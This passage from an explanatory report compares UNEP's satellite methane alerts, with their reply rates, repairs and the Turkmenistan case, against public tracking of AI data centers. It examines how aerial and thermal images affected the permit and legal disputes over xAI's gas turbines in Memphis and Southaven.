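The same problem affects ordinary leaks. At a constant 946 kg/h, the leak in the worked example would release about 8,300 metric tons a year. If satellites found it on only three of ten clear passes, an estimate of about 2,500 metric tons would be more reasonable. That estimate still assumes the site emitted nothing on the other seven passes, though it may have been leaking at a rate too low to detect. It also assumes the site leaks the same way at night and under cloud.

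### How data-center estimates compare

Methane satellites detect the gas directly, so analysts mainly need the wind speed to calculate a leak rate. With an image of a data center, they have to infer the power use from the cooling machines and then the chips from the power use, and each inference could be wrong.

Data center estimates still have not been blind-tested. Epoch AI's uncertainty factor of 1.4 for power looks better than the methane results, but it is the institute's own judgment. Methane teams also judged their own uncertainty, and in 2022 their 95% ranges contained the true rate only 70% of the time. Epoch AI's range could be too narrow for similar reasons.

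Methane teams often measure the same source independently. According to *Analysis of Local Methane Emissions Using Near-Simultaneous Multi-Satellite Observations* (2025), GHGSat's satellite and EnMAP photographed a landfill in Buenos Aires 97 seconds apart. In Stanford's 2022 test, two teams estimated 1,600 and 700 kg/h from the same image, which showed how much the choice of method mattered. But teams that agree could share an error, since seven of the 15 teams in 2025 used the same weather model for wind. Outsiders can't compare Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis in this way without paying for SemiAnalysis's figures.

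### A blind test for data centers

Researchers could adapt Stanford's design. A university or an auditor would ask companies for confidential records of about 30 data-center buildings, including their IT power, chips and opening dates. It would leave out buildings whose capacity is already public or that a team had used to tune its model. The teams would then work in stages:

1. Estimate each building's IT power from satellite images alone.
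2. Revise the estimate with permits and other public documents.
3. Estimate the computing capacity in H100e.
4. Learn which chips are inside and estimate the computing capacity again.

Telling the teams which chips a data center uses would serve the same purpose as revealing the wind speed in the methane tests. If their estimates of computing capacity then improved a lot, much of the earlier error would have come from wrong guesses about the chips. Each team would submit a range with every estimate, and the organizers would keep the true values secret until every team had finished.

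The test would also need decoys, such as warehouses, Bitcoin mines and finished data centers with no servers. An organizer can't switch a data center off for a morning, but could pick random past dates and ask teams whether the site was running. To test how well teams find sites, the organizer could give them a whole county to search without saying how many data centers it contains.

If a team's 80% ranges are accurate, they should contain the true power of about 24 out of 30 buildings. If they contained it for only 18, the ranges would almost certainly be too narrow.

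The hardest part would be getting companies to participate. Those that agreed might have simpler sites than the rest, and many would refuse to reveal their chips even to an auditor. An easier version, which needs no cooperation, would be for teams to publish dated estimates for sites whose owners are likely to disclose their capacity soon, then compare them with what the owners report. Oracle's statement about Abilene in September 2026 would have been a good opportunity if several teams had first estimated the site's power from images alone.

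## What governments and companies did after methane alerts

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which uses satellite data to alert governments and companies to large leaks they could stop. UNEP started a pilot in January 2023 and full operation that December. It records who replies and which leaks end, so outsiders can follow what happened after each alert.

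### From a detection to a confirmed repair

The International Energy Agency (IEA) wrote a guide for governments with UNEP's help. The IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* describes the process:

1. **Detection.** Software scans every new satellite image for possible plumes.
2. **Expert check.** At least two specialists independently review each candidate, looking at cloud, wind direction and the site's history. Analysts then match the plume to a facility and a likely operator.
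3. **Notice.** UNEP emails the government's named contact, usually one to seven days after the detection. The email includes the coordinates, the time, the estimated leak rate and images. If the government has named nobody, the notice goes to its representative at UNEP. Companies in UNEP's voluntary reporting partnership, OGMP 2.0, also get notices directly.
4. **Reply.** The contact asks the operator what happened and passes the answer on to UNEP.
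5. **Confirmation.** UNEP checks later satellite images to see whether the leak has stopped.

UNEP publishes the detection 30 days after the notice, which gives the operator time to act before the public finds out. UNEP also shows whether anyone replied to the notice.

The expert check makes false alarms rare. The MARS team raised none with Sentinel-2 in Stanford's 2025 test, though it missed nearly every release. If an operator arrives and finds no leak, the alert may still have been correct, because the leak may have ended.

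### Alerts, replies and repairs

A government or company can reply to an alert without fixing the leak. The operator may say that planned maintenance caused the plume, or that it hasn't found the source, and UNEP counts either answer if it contains enough information. News stories often confuse replies with action. UN News' *Most major methane leak alerts ignored despite climate threat* (2025) reported that governments and companies were "acting on" about 12% of alerts, when they had replied to 12%. In 2026, UNEP set a goal of helping countries reply to 80% of alerts by 2030, which Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) described as a plan to "investigate and fix" 80% of leaks.

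| Date | Alerts with a reply | Confirmed cases | Countries replying to at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1% | 6 | Not given |
| October 2025 | 12% | 25 in 10 countries | Not given |
| June 2026 | 13% | Over 40 in 10 countries | 10 |
| November 2026 | Not given | 46 in 13 countries | 13 |

The first row comes from UNEP's *Methane emissions tracking system proves its worth* (2024), which reports 15 replies to 1,200 notices. The second row comes from UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025), which also reports that 19 of the 25 cases were new, leaving six for the year before. The 13% is from UNEP (2026), and Business News This Week (2026) reprinted the November totals from a UNEP statement.

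UNEP has kept roughly the same definition of a response but changed what it counts. UNEP's *Invisible but not unseen* (2024) defined a response as "plume-level information provided to UNEP." By 2026, a response meant that someone had investigated the alert and sent information back. Until 2025, UNEP sent a notice for each plume, meaning each separate observation of escaping gas. It now groups plumes by source, such as a single leaking pipe.

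The change can have a large effect on the percentage. Suppose satellites detect nine sources once each and a tenth source 31 times, and only the operator of the tenth replies:

By source: 1 ÷ 10 = 10%

By plume, if the reply covers all its plumes: 31 ÷ 40 ≈ 78%

By plume, if the reply covers only one: 1 ÷ 40 = 2.5%

The rise from 1% to 12% may therefore not be a true twelvefold increase. Replies did become much more common, though. In October 2025 UNEP said that over 900 sources, or 88%, had received no reply:

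900 ÷ 88% ≈ 1,020 sources

1,020 × 12% ≈ 120 sources with a reply

That is about eight times the 15 replies of a year earlier, even though one source can have many plumes.

The MARS team gave a fuller count in early 2026. Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues (2026), in *Three years of UNEP’s Methane Alert and Response System*, reported notices for more than 1,500 sources, information about the cause or status of more than 170, and repairs at nearly 25:

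170 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 11% with a reply

25 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 1.7% with a confirmed repair

UNEP listed ten countries at 80% in June and said in November that Azerbaijan, Canada, Iraq and Libya had since joined them. That would make 14, but UNEP gave the total as 13. One country may have fallen back below 80%, which can easily happen when a government receives only a few alerts.

### Turkmenistan

Turkmenistan is the best-known case in which publicity may have led to repairs. In March 2023 the Guardian reported that the country had more super-emitters than any other. In May it reported that methane from the country's two main fossil fuel fields had caused more warming in 2022 than all the United Kingdom's carbon emissions. Turkmenistan joined the Global Methane Pledge that December, committing to a collective goal of cutting methane emissions by 30% by 2030. UNEP confirmed the first repairs in November 2024.

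The Guardian returned to the subject in August 2026. Irish Examiner's *‘Breakthrough’ as Turkmenistan starts fixing ‘mindboggling’ methane mega-leaks*, a reprint of that article, reports that the country had received 192 alerts in a year, replied to about 20% of them and stopped eight leaks:

192 × 20% ≈ 38 alerts with a reply

The eight repairs took place over a longer period, from November 2024 to March 2026, so dividing eight by 192 would not give a repair rate. Progres.Online's *Limited Response to Methane Emissions Notifications in Turkmenistan* had already reported all eight from UNEP's April data, so UNEP added no Turkmen repairs between April and August.

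Repairs could be quick. On June 22, 2025, satellites detected two leaking pipelines at a gas field called 10 yyl Abadanchylyk, and the state company Turkmengaz repaired both two days later. But UNEP had already sent a notice about one of them in October 2024. If that pipe leaked throughout, Turkmengaz left it unrepaired for about eight months after the notice.

Publicity probably helped persuade the government to cooperate. Unnamed sources in Ashgabat, the capital, told the Guardian that its scrutiny was the "critical step" in getting officials to work with foreign partners. The government joined the pledge seven months after the second article, which fits that account. However, the newspaper was reporting on its own influence, and readers can't question its sources. Neighboring Kazakhstan also had eight confirmed cases, dated from October 2024 to March 2026. The two countries started repairs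 within about a month of each other, which suggests that a shared factor, such as the growth of MARS, also mattered.

Diplomacy led Turkmenistan to name a contact for UNEP's methane alerts. Officials have also discussed methane rules with the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, which says the government wants to understand the EU's import standards. But according to The Times of Central Asia's *Turkmenistan Methane Emissions Under Scrutiny After 192 UN Alerts* (2026), most of the country's gas exports go to China, and the pipeline that could carry large volumes toward Europe doesn't exist yet. Any reward for meeting EU standards through access to the European market is therefore a long way off.

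**Technical help** is easiest to connect to particular repairs when it consists of the alerts themselves, which show the operator where to look. UNEP also studied a larger project in Turkmenistan that could cut methane emissions by four million metric tons a year. Training came too late to explain most of the eight repairs. The UN's development agency opened a course in Ashgabat on reducing methane on March 25, 2026, the same month as the last repair (UNDP, 2026).

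**The value of the gas** makes a repair cheaper but can't explain why repairs began in 2024. A metric ton of methane is roughly 1,400 cubic meters of gas. At an illustrative price of $100 per 1,000 cubic meters, a leak of one metric ton an hour would waste:

8,760 hours × 1,400 m³ × $0.10 per m³ ≈ $1.2 million a year

The gas was worth saving before 2023 too, but Aris (2026) writes in *Turkmenistan starts plugging its methane mega-leaks* that the state ignored the leaks for years because gas was cheap enough to waste.

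Eight repairs have not visibly reduced Turkmenistan's overall methane emissions. Meghan Demeter, who manages MARS, told the Guardian that they were "not yet a breakthrough in the overall magnitude of emissions." Turkmenistan still had three of the six largest leaks that MARS detected worldwide in the six months to August 2026. The IEA found that emissions from super-emitters there grew by more than 15% a year between 2020 and 2023, or over 50% in total. Most of that growth came before the alerts, so it shows how much the repairs would have to offset, not whether the alerts worked.

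### What high-response countries do differently

Countries that reply to methane alerts usually have a named contact. According to the IEA, governments with a named contact respond to alerts about nearly a third of sources. The rate is 2% in the 14 countries that have received alerts without naming a contact, and nine of them have never replied.

The IEA attributes this gap to naming a contact, but some of it must have another cause, because governments that already want to cut methane are more likely to name one. Having a contact also doesn't guarantee replies. UNEP's 2025 list includes one for the United States, which received 138 alerts in the year to August 2026 and replied to none.

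It seems to matter more whether the contact can get leaks stopped. In Yemen, the contact works inside the national oil company, which investigates every alert despite having little detection equipment. The company has replaced more than 50 leaking valves at one site and has temporarily shut fields when repairs failed. In Argentina, the provinces own the oil and gas under the constitution, so the alerts go to provincial officials, who already regulate the operators.

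In Neuquén, one of those provinces, provincial inspectors visited a site after a notice from MARS and found that the operator had released gas without burning it, contrary to what it had first told them. Companies there need a permit to vent gas this way. The province gave the operator two days to apply for proper authorization and ten days to stop the venting and install a remote ignition system. Within weeks, UNEP saw a working flare and no further plume in satellite images.

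The IEA wants other governments to have similar powers, including the right to demand information and repairs. It also recommends deadlines, which depend on the leak rate and on whether the site has leaked before:

| Step | Urgent | Fast | Regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign an official and classify the alert | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days |
| Notify the operator | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days |
| Operator finds the source, acts or plans a repair, and reports | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
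| Official checks the report and follows up | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Record the case and inform UNEP | 8 days | 16 days | 24 days |
| **Total** | **30 days** | **60 days** | **90 days** |

A leak above five metric tons an hour is urgent, and is among the largest quarter of those MARS has detected. Finding the source doesn't always require advanced equipment. An operator in Kazakhstan found a leaking valve by looking, listening, smelling and applying soap foam, then replaced it. Companies also have their own manual, the *Satellite Methane Detection Response Playbook* (2025) from OGCI, a group of large oil producers.

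The deadlines are voluntary, and a government can meet them with a plan instead of a repair. A plan is sensible when the repair requires a long shutdown, but large leaks may continue even when the reply rate is high. Mexico replied to all 23 of its alerts in the year to August 2026, yet hadn't finished fixing an offshore leak of 37 metric tons an hour, the largest that MARS had detected. In November UNEP reported new confirmation that a leak in Mexico had stopped, but didn't say in its announcement which one.

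Counting countries can also exaggerate progress, because each country counts once no matter how many alerts it receives. The United States received six times as many alerts as Mexico. Iran, Russia and China didn't reply to any of their alerts either.

### When outside data has legal force

A MARS alert doesn't oblige anyone to act. In Neuquén, the province's permit law created the obligation, and inspectors used the alert to see where to apply it. Any government with similar rules could use satellite data this way without a new law on satellites.

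The United States designed a more direct route in a 2024 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule for oil and gas sites. The rule's super-emitter program lets certified outside groups report leaks of at least 100 kg/h using approved remote-sensing methods. Once the EPA has reviewed a report and sent it to the operator, the operator is legally required to start investigating within five days and report its findings within 15. In 2025, however, the EPA postponed the program to January 2027. On that schedule, the program did not require operators to act on outside reports in 2026.

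The European Union's methane regulation puts pressure on foreign producers through their customers. The Times of Central Asia gave this timetable in September 2026 for gas under contracts signed or renewed after August 4, 2024:

- From January 1, 2027, importers must show that the gas was produced under methane oversight equivalent to the EU's, or that it meets an accepted company-level standard.
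- From August 5, 2028, they must report its methane intensity, the emissions relative to the amount of fuel produced.
- From August 5, 2030, the gas must stay below a maximum intensity set by the European Commission.

For older contracts, importers need only make all reasonable efforts to get the information. Satellite alerts don't trigger any of these duties, which fall on the importer in Europe rather than the company with the leaking pipe. Satellite data could still give a buyer reason to doubt a producer that reports low emissions while large plumes keep appearing over its field. The rules have much less influence on producers that sell outside Europe, as Turkmenistan mostly does.

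### Did the alerts cause the repairs?

UNEP decides which cases to count, and it has a reason to show donors that the program works. The 25 cases it counted in 2025 were ones that MARS "facilitated or verified," which can include leaks that ended for reasons other than an alert. On June 6, 2025, strong wind put out a flare at Zaggut in Libya, and the operator relit it after about four hours. Notices usually take at least a day, so this one almost certainly arrived after the leak had ended. At an Iraqi pipeline that had leaked since late 2023, satellites no longer detected gas by September 2024. The only contact with the operator that UNEP describes came after that, when the operator explained the repair.

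Other cases are much stronger evidence that alerts led to repairs. In Algeria, a faulty flare had released methane for almost 40 years before it was repaired following an alert, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. In Kazakhstan, notices led directly to the inspection that found the leaking valve. MARS clearly caused some repairs, but probably fewer than its total suggests.

Leaks also end by themselves. According to Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues, governments and companies that replied to alerts attributed most plumes to short, permitted events, such as planned work and emergency releases. If those explanations are right, many of the emissions needed no repair, and the repair rate is low partly because satellites detect these short events. But the explanations come from the people responsible for the emissions and cover only about one source in nine. In Neuquén, an inspection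 disproved the operator's explanation.

UNEP's climate benefit is even harder to interpret than its case count. In November 2026 it announced cuts equal to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) contains an earlier version, almost 24 million cars, and says that the repaired sources had emitted an estimated 1.2 million metric tons of methane:

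1.2 million metric tons ÷ 24 million cars = 0.05 metric tons per car

UNEP's November figures for five new cases (125,000 metric tons and 2.5 million cars) give the same ratio. UNEP therefore appears to count the gas that the sources released before they stopped as the benefit. The real saving is the gas they would have released afterward, which could be far larger for a broken pipeline and close to zero for a flare that went out for four hours.

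Even generous totals are small compared with the industry's emissions. Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates greenhouse gas emissions, puts methane from oil and gas production at 70.4 million metric tons in 2025. Satellites detected nearly 5 million metric tons from very large oil and gas leaks in 2024, according to the IEA:

5 ÷ 70.4 ≈ 7%

Stopping all of those leaks would therefore cut the industry's methane emissions by roughly 7% if nothing else changed, but new leaks or higher production could cancel out much of that. Climate TRACE's estimate for 2025 is 3.2% lower than an earlier one, but a global decline of that size could have many causes besides alerts.

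Researchers would need a comparison group to separate the effect of alerts from ordinary repairs, and UNEP's case count doesn't provide one. They could use the satellite archives to compare how long persistent leaks lasted before 2023 and after MARS began sending notices. They would have to match leaks by size, country and type of equipment, and leave out those that lasted only a few hours. They could also follow countries before and after they named a contact, alongside countries that named one later. If leaks started ending sooner only after each country named its contact, that would be much better evidence than the difference in reply rates.

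## Whether public tracking of data centers changed what developers and governments do

UNEP sends each methane alert to someone responsible for acting on it. Data-center trackers mostly publish their findings without doing this, so it is harder to tell whether anyone acted on them. The best-documented test is the dispute over the gas turbines that power Elon Musk's Colossus data centers. Images from an environmental law group and a newsroom, not from Epoch AI or SemiAnalysis, contradicted an official statement, and the permits and court rulings that followed all have known dates.

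### The turbines in Memphis

When xAI announced its first Memphis data center in June 2024, the local chamber of commerce refused to say where it would be, citing "global security concerns." Some city council members learned about the project only that day or the night before, according to Michigan Public (2024). Residents soon noticed gas turbines at the site. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit that represents several local groups, asked the county for the permits that August and learned there were none, as it recounts in *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*.

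xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. Aerial photographs taken in March showed 35, with a combined capacity of 422 MW, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. The Federation of American Scientists guide describes 15 of the turbines as permitted, but at that point xAI had only applied.

Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, then said xAI had told him that only 15 were running. At the average size, 15 turbines could have supplied:

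422 MW ÷ 35 × 15 ≈ 181 MW

The first phase of the data center began drawing 150 MW from the grid soon afterward, so the claim could have been true, and photographs of parked turbines couldn't disprove it. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) arranged a second flight with a thermal camera. That flight found 33 of the 35 turbines giving off significant heat, according to SELC's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger*. One flight can't show how many hours each turbine ran, but it is strong evidence that far more than 15 were in use.

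The effect on xAI is less clear. In early May the chamber announced that workers were removing turbines, and Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry* linked the removal to the images. In *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025), the chamber instead attributed it to a new substation that had connected the site to the grid. About half of the operating turbines would keep running until a second substation was ready, expected that fall, and would then serve as backup power. Half of 33 is about 16, so the site kept roughly as many turbines as the 15 xAI had applied for in January, before anyone published the photographs.

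People also disagree about what made xAI remove the rest of the turbines. SELC points to the legal notice it sent on June 17 on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*, by staff of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, says xAI removed the turbines only after it got its permit. Both accounts of the timing could be right, because the permit came two weeks after the notice. But some removals came before both the notice and the permit. The NAACP's *Elon Musk's xAI threatened with lawsuit over air pollution* (2025) says satellite images already showed that xAI had removed some smaller turbines and installed three larger ones.

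The images didn't persuade the county to be stricter. Hundreds of people attended a permit hearing on April 25, but according to Memphis Flyer, county commissioners had asked for one in early April, at about the time the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) released the photographs. The health department granted the permit for 15 turbines on July 2, according to SELC's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). SELC says the same decision let any company run "temporary" turbines without a permit. A local board dismissed SELC's appeals as moot that December.

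In August 2025 the city council voted to spend 25% of the tax revenue from xAI on the communities closest to its facilities. According to Fortune (2025), xAI expected its taxes to exceed $100 million by 2026. A quarter of that would be $25 million, though the total may include taxes that don't go to the city. SELC credits months of local advocacy for the vote, and the images were one argument among several in that advocacy.

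### The power plant in Southaven

For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator, MDEQ, told the company that the turbines needed no air permits. According to Stan (2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*), MDEQ considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months. The public found out in November, when neighbors complained about the noise.

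In January 2026 the EPA stated in a rule that even portable turbines need permits. The images are unlikely to have caused the rule, because the EPA had proposed it in late 2024, before the Memphis flights, and it restated a position the agency had held for decades. Nearly two weeks after the rule, the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight flew a thermal drone over Southaven and found 15 unpermitted turbines running. Truthdig's reprint of Floodlight's story, *Thermal Drone Footage Shows Musk’s AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*, includes MDEQ's reply that the turbines were still exempt under state law. In March MDEQ approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines.

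Thermal images were more useful in Memphis, where people disagreed about how many turbines were running. In Southaven the regulator already knew the turbines were running and thought they were legal, so better images couldn't settle the argument.

The later turbine counts came mostly from documents. xAI said in January that it was running 27 turbines. By June, court filings put the number at 57, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In July, Reuters found a count of 59 in emails between regulators and the company's representatives. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, treated this as evidence that the January figure was too low. But xAI had kept adding turbines, so 27 may have been accurate at the time.

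Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, puts the count at 69 by July, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW. Epoch AI's June estimate for Colossus 2 comes to about 1,324 MW of total facility power:

1,775 MW ÷ 1,324 MW ≈ 1.34

Anyone who used the turbines to measure the data center would have overstated its size by about a third.

The NAACP sued in April 2026, and the federal government took xAI's side in June. The main steps since then are:

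| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 30 | SpaceXAI announces an agreed order with MDEQ to remove all 69 temporary turbines on a fixed schedule |
| October 19 | The court refuses the Justice Department's request to end the NAACP's case |
| October 30 | Judge Debra Brown refuses xAI's own request and rules that the turbines aren't "mobile sources" |
| November 9–10 | Mississippi's permit board upholds the permit for 41 permanent turbines |
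| November 30 | The federal government asks for permission to appeal |

The exemption's 12-month limit explains the removal order better than Representative Frank Pallone's critical letter does. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026) mentions the two together, but Pallone sent the letter only two days before the order, which left very little time to negotiate it. According to the complaint, xAI had installed the first turbines in August 2025, so they would reach the limit in August 2026. The NAACP had also asked the court in May to shut the turbines down. The lawsuit and the reporting probably added pressure, but the company would soon have needed another arrangement anyway.

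The October 30 ruling is the most important legal result so far, although it decides only that the case can continue. The decision depended on the definition of a mobile source, not on how many turbines the images showed. The court hadn't yet ruled on the request for a shutdown (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). MDEQ says it isn't a party to the case and isn't bound by the ruling. Ten days after the ruling, the permit board sided with the company (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, 2026). *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) describes the government's latest filing.

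Newer satellite evidence came too late for the board to consider. On November 14, the Daily Memphian reported that researchers using a NASA satellite had estimated the plant's nitrogen oxide emissions at about 19 times the level the permit anticipates (Myers, 2026, *Study: Southaven Power Plant Emissions 19 Times Permit Level*). The permit is for the permanent turbines, and the temporary ones were running outside it, so the ratio compares the plant's emissions with what was planned and doesn't measure the size of a permit violation.

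### How developers responded

Exposure led to at least one small disclosure. In July 2026 someone posted on X drone footage of a new building at the Colossus site. Musk replied that the building would hold 220,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in a denser layout than the one next to it. SpaceX had already mentioned at least 220,000 more GB300s in its share-sale filing, so the main new information was which building they would go into. This is valuable to trackers because the chip type is usually the weakest part of an estimate.

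Companies made the larger disclosures because they were answering to investors. SpaceX published the power of its first two clusters because it was selling shares to the public, and Oracle gave its 618 MW figure for Abilene on an earnings call. Neither company presented its disclosure as a reply to Epoch AI.

There is no clear case of a company publicly correcting a claim because a tracker had contradicted it. Epoch AI's images undercut Musk's statement that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, but the lower figures came out months later in the share-sale filing. Trackers have more often been corrected themselves, as when an industry expert told Epoch AI that it had assigned Meta's H100s to the wrong buildings.

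No developer is known to have moved or redesigned an AI data center because a tracker had published it, either. Microsoft changed its plans for part of the Fairwater site in Wisconsin after Epoch AI had written about it, but no evidence links the two. In Southaven, xAI built a $7 million sound wall and says it is investing in pollution controls for its mobile turbines. Those steps address noise and emissions, which neighbors had complained about without relying on satellite images.

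Most of the known secrecy began before outsiders identified the sites, so it can't have been a reaction to being exposed. Amazon already had its non-disclosure agreement with officials in Madison County when outsiders identified the site there. Google applied for its Omaha permits as Westwood Solutions. xAI used CTC Property for its Memphis permit and MZX Tech to buy the Southaven plant. A subsidiary can have ordinary legal and tax purposes, but an unfamiliar name on a permit also makes the site harder to find.

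The fence at Southaven, which is covered in black privacy fabric, is a more ambiguous case. One resident told Floodlight that she first learned of the project when black fences went up across the street. xAI bought the site three months after the Memphis flights, so it may have wanted to avoid a repeat, but many building sites have screened fences, and fabric doesn't block a camera overhead. Nobody has documented a company hiding its cooling equipment or turbines from satellites in response to a tracker.

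### How governments used the data

Officials' use of outside evidence is easy to document. In April 2026 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse cited the Memphis thermal images in a letter asking the EPA what it would do about Southaven. He is the senior Democrat on the Senate's environment committee, but Republicans control it, so he had little power to force an answer. The EPA had taken no action by then. Two months later, according to Mississippi Free Press (2026), the Justice Department argued in court that the NAACP's lawsuit threatened national security by seeking to cut off power for AI that supports military operations.

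The images had reached Congress, but the federal government went against what Whitehouse wanted because other considerations were stronger. The Pentagon had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and a Pentagon official told the court that xAI's Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work.

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by a panel of experts for some 30 governments, also drew on Epoch AI's estimates of the computing used to train AI models. This shows that officials and their advisers find the data useful, but not that any government made a different decision because of it. No law or permit ruling is known to be based on an Epoch AI estimate for a particular data center.

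Epoch AI's data-center database could not have prompted the European Union's energy-reporting requirement, because the requirement came first. The EU adopted its revised Energy Efficiency Directive in 2023. Data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report their energy and water use every year, and the first reports to the EU's database were due in September 2024. Epoch AI's database opened 14 months after that deadline.

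The threshold is low compared with the sites in this field. At 1,452 watts for each H100, it corresponds to:

500,000 W ÷ 1,452 W ≈ 344 chips

The EU could therefore collect figures for data centers far too small to interest satellite analysts. But it publishes national and EU-wide totals and keeps figures for individual sites confidential. Outsiders can check their own totals against these, but can't use them to correct an entry for a single building.

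In the United States, the Colossus dispute has led to requests for information instead of a general duty to report. Pallone asked Musk for details of the sites' turbines and power use. Whitehouse and two other senators wrote to eight companies planning 12 new gas plants for data centers. Such letters cover only the companies that receive them, and those companies can answer selectively. Malaysia's planned disclosure of chip imports and power use would go further, although it isn't evident that trackers prompted it either.

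### The case against publication

In 2024 the Memphis chamber gave security as its reason for secrecy, and that reason has been harder to dismiss since the war with Iran. In March 2026 Amazon said drones had struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. These were cloud facilities, not sites built mainly for AI, but an attacker could target either.

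There is no public evidence that the attackers used a tracker's database. A government with long-range drones can usually get its own satellite images and maps. Large data centers are also visible in free satellite images, and permits often give their street addresses. Removing a site from Epoch AI's list would therefore do little to hide it from a military.

The argument is stronger for saboteurs with few resources. They could learn more from an image that labels the substation than from an estimate of 500 MW. Trackers could publish the capacity and withhold the labeled image, but their work would then be harder to check. Epoch AI already accepts a similar trade-off for the anonymized Chinese systems in its database of GPU clusters. Delaying publication would help less than it does with methane, because a leak may end within 30 days but a data center will still be there.

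Companies can also object that trackers help their rivals. A competitor that knows when a site will open can guess when its owner will have more computing power for training or for customers. But the largest competitors can already afford SemiAnalysis's model or their own analysts, so free data mostly helps people who can't. The trackers' forecasts are also rough, as Epoch AI's missed gigawatt dates show.

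Publication can also fuel local conflict. The Memphis photographs gave opponents a striking turbine count two weeks before the hearing, and nearly every speaker opposed the permit. In Southaven, though, the conflict started with noise that residents could hear from their homes, which keeping the turbine count secret would not have reduced. Residents have since filed a separate class action over the noise.

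A wrong estimate is a more serious problem, because people may organize against something that isn't there. If Epoch AI had published its mistaken estimate of 1.5 GW for Microsoft's first Fairwater building, residents might have campaigned against a site four times as large as the real one. Trackers can reduce that risk by giving error ranges and asking the company for comment before publishing. Officials can also reduce it by publishing the permits, since rumors spread more easily when the real figure isn't public.

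### What methane alerts have that data-center trackers lack

The methane cases suggest that information is more likely to lead to action when it reaches someone responsible, describes something everyone agrees is wrong, and points to a cheap repair. UNEP's public count of replies also shows which governments ignore their alerts.

| | Methane alert | xAI's turbines | Epoch AI's entry for a data center |
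|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Named contact in many countries | County, state and federal regulators | Nobody in particular |
| Agreed fault | Usually, if the leak wasn't planned | No | None, since a large data center is legal |
| Cheap repair | Often | No | Nothing to repair |
| Count of replies | Yes | No | No |

SELC wrote to the Shelby County Health Department about the turbines in August 2024 and again in April 2025. The county did not agree that there was a violation, because it thought the turbines were exempt.

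A second dispute at Southaven shows how much that matters. During a meeting in July 2026, MDEQ learned that SpaceXAI had started construction on about 30 acres without the required stormwater permits. Its staff visited the next day and confirmed it, and the agency sent two violation notices 25 days after the visit, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. The company said it was cooperating and told investors that it could owe up to $6.1 million. At the maximum fine of $25,000 a day, that would be:

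$6,100,000 ÷ $25,000 = 244 days of violations

The days could be divided between the two properties. MDEQ had let the same company run dozens of turbines for months, but this time it accepted that the missing water permits broke state law. Outside trackers don't seem to have played any part, although satellite images could have shown the construction that began on one of the properties around the start of 2026.

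The cost of stopping is the other big difference. A gas company that repairs a leak can sell the gas it saves. A data center that turns off its turbines loses computing time. Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. At the low end, the 946 MW of IT power that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in June would earn:

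946 × $10 million ÷ 365 ≈ $26 million a day

The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, which would total about $8.6 million a day even if the court counted each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation. The revenue estimate is rough and doesn't measure profit, but it helps explain why photographs and the threat of a fine didn't make xAI stop.

Trackers could copy the parts of the methane system that don't depend on cost. A tracker that found 35 turbines at a site with an application for 15 could send a dated notice to the permit office and the company, ask both for an explanation, and publish whether they replied. Epoch AI's update log records how its estimates change, but not whether a company or regulator ever responded to one. Such notices would work best for breaches of a specific permit, such as extra generators or construction without approval, and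 would do nothing about a data center that is simply very large.
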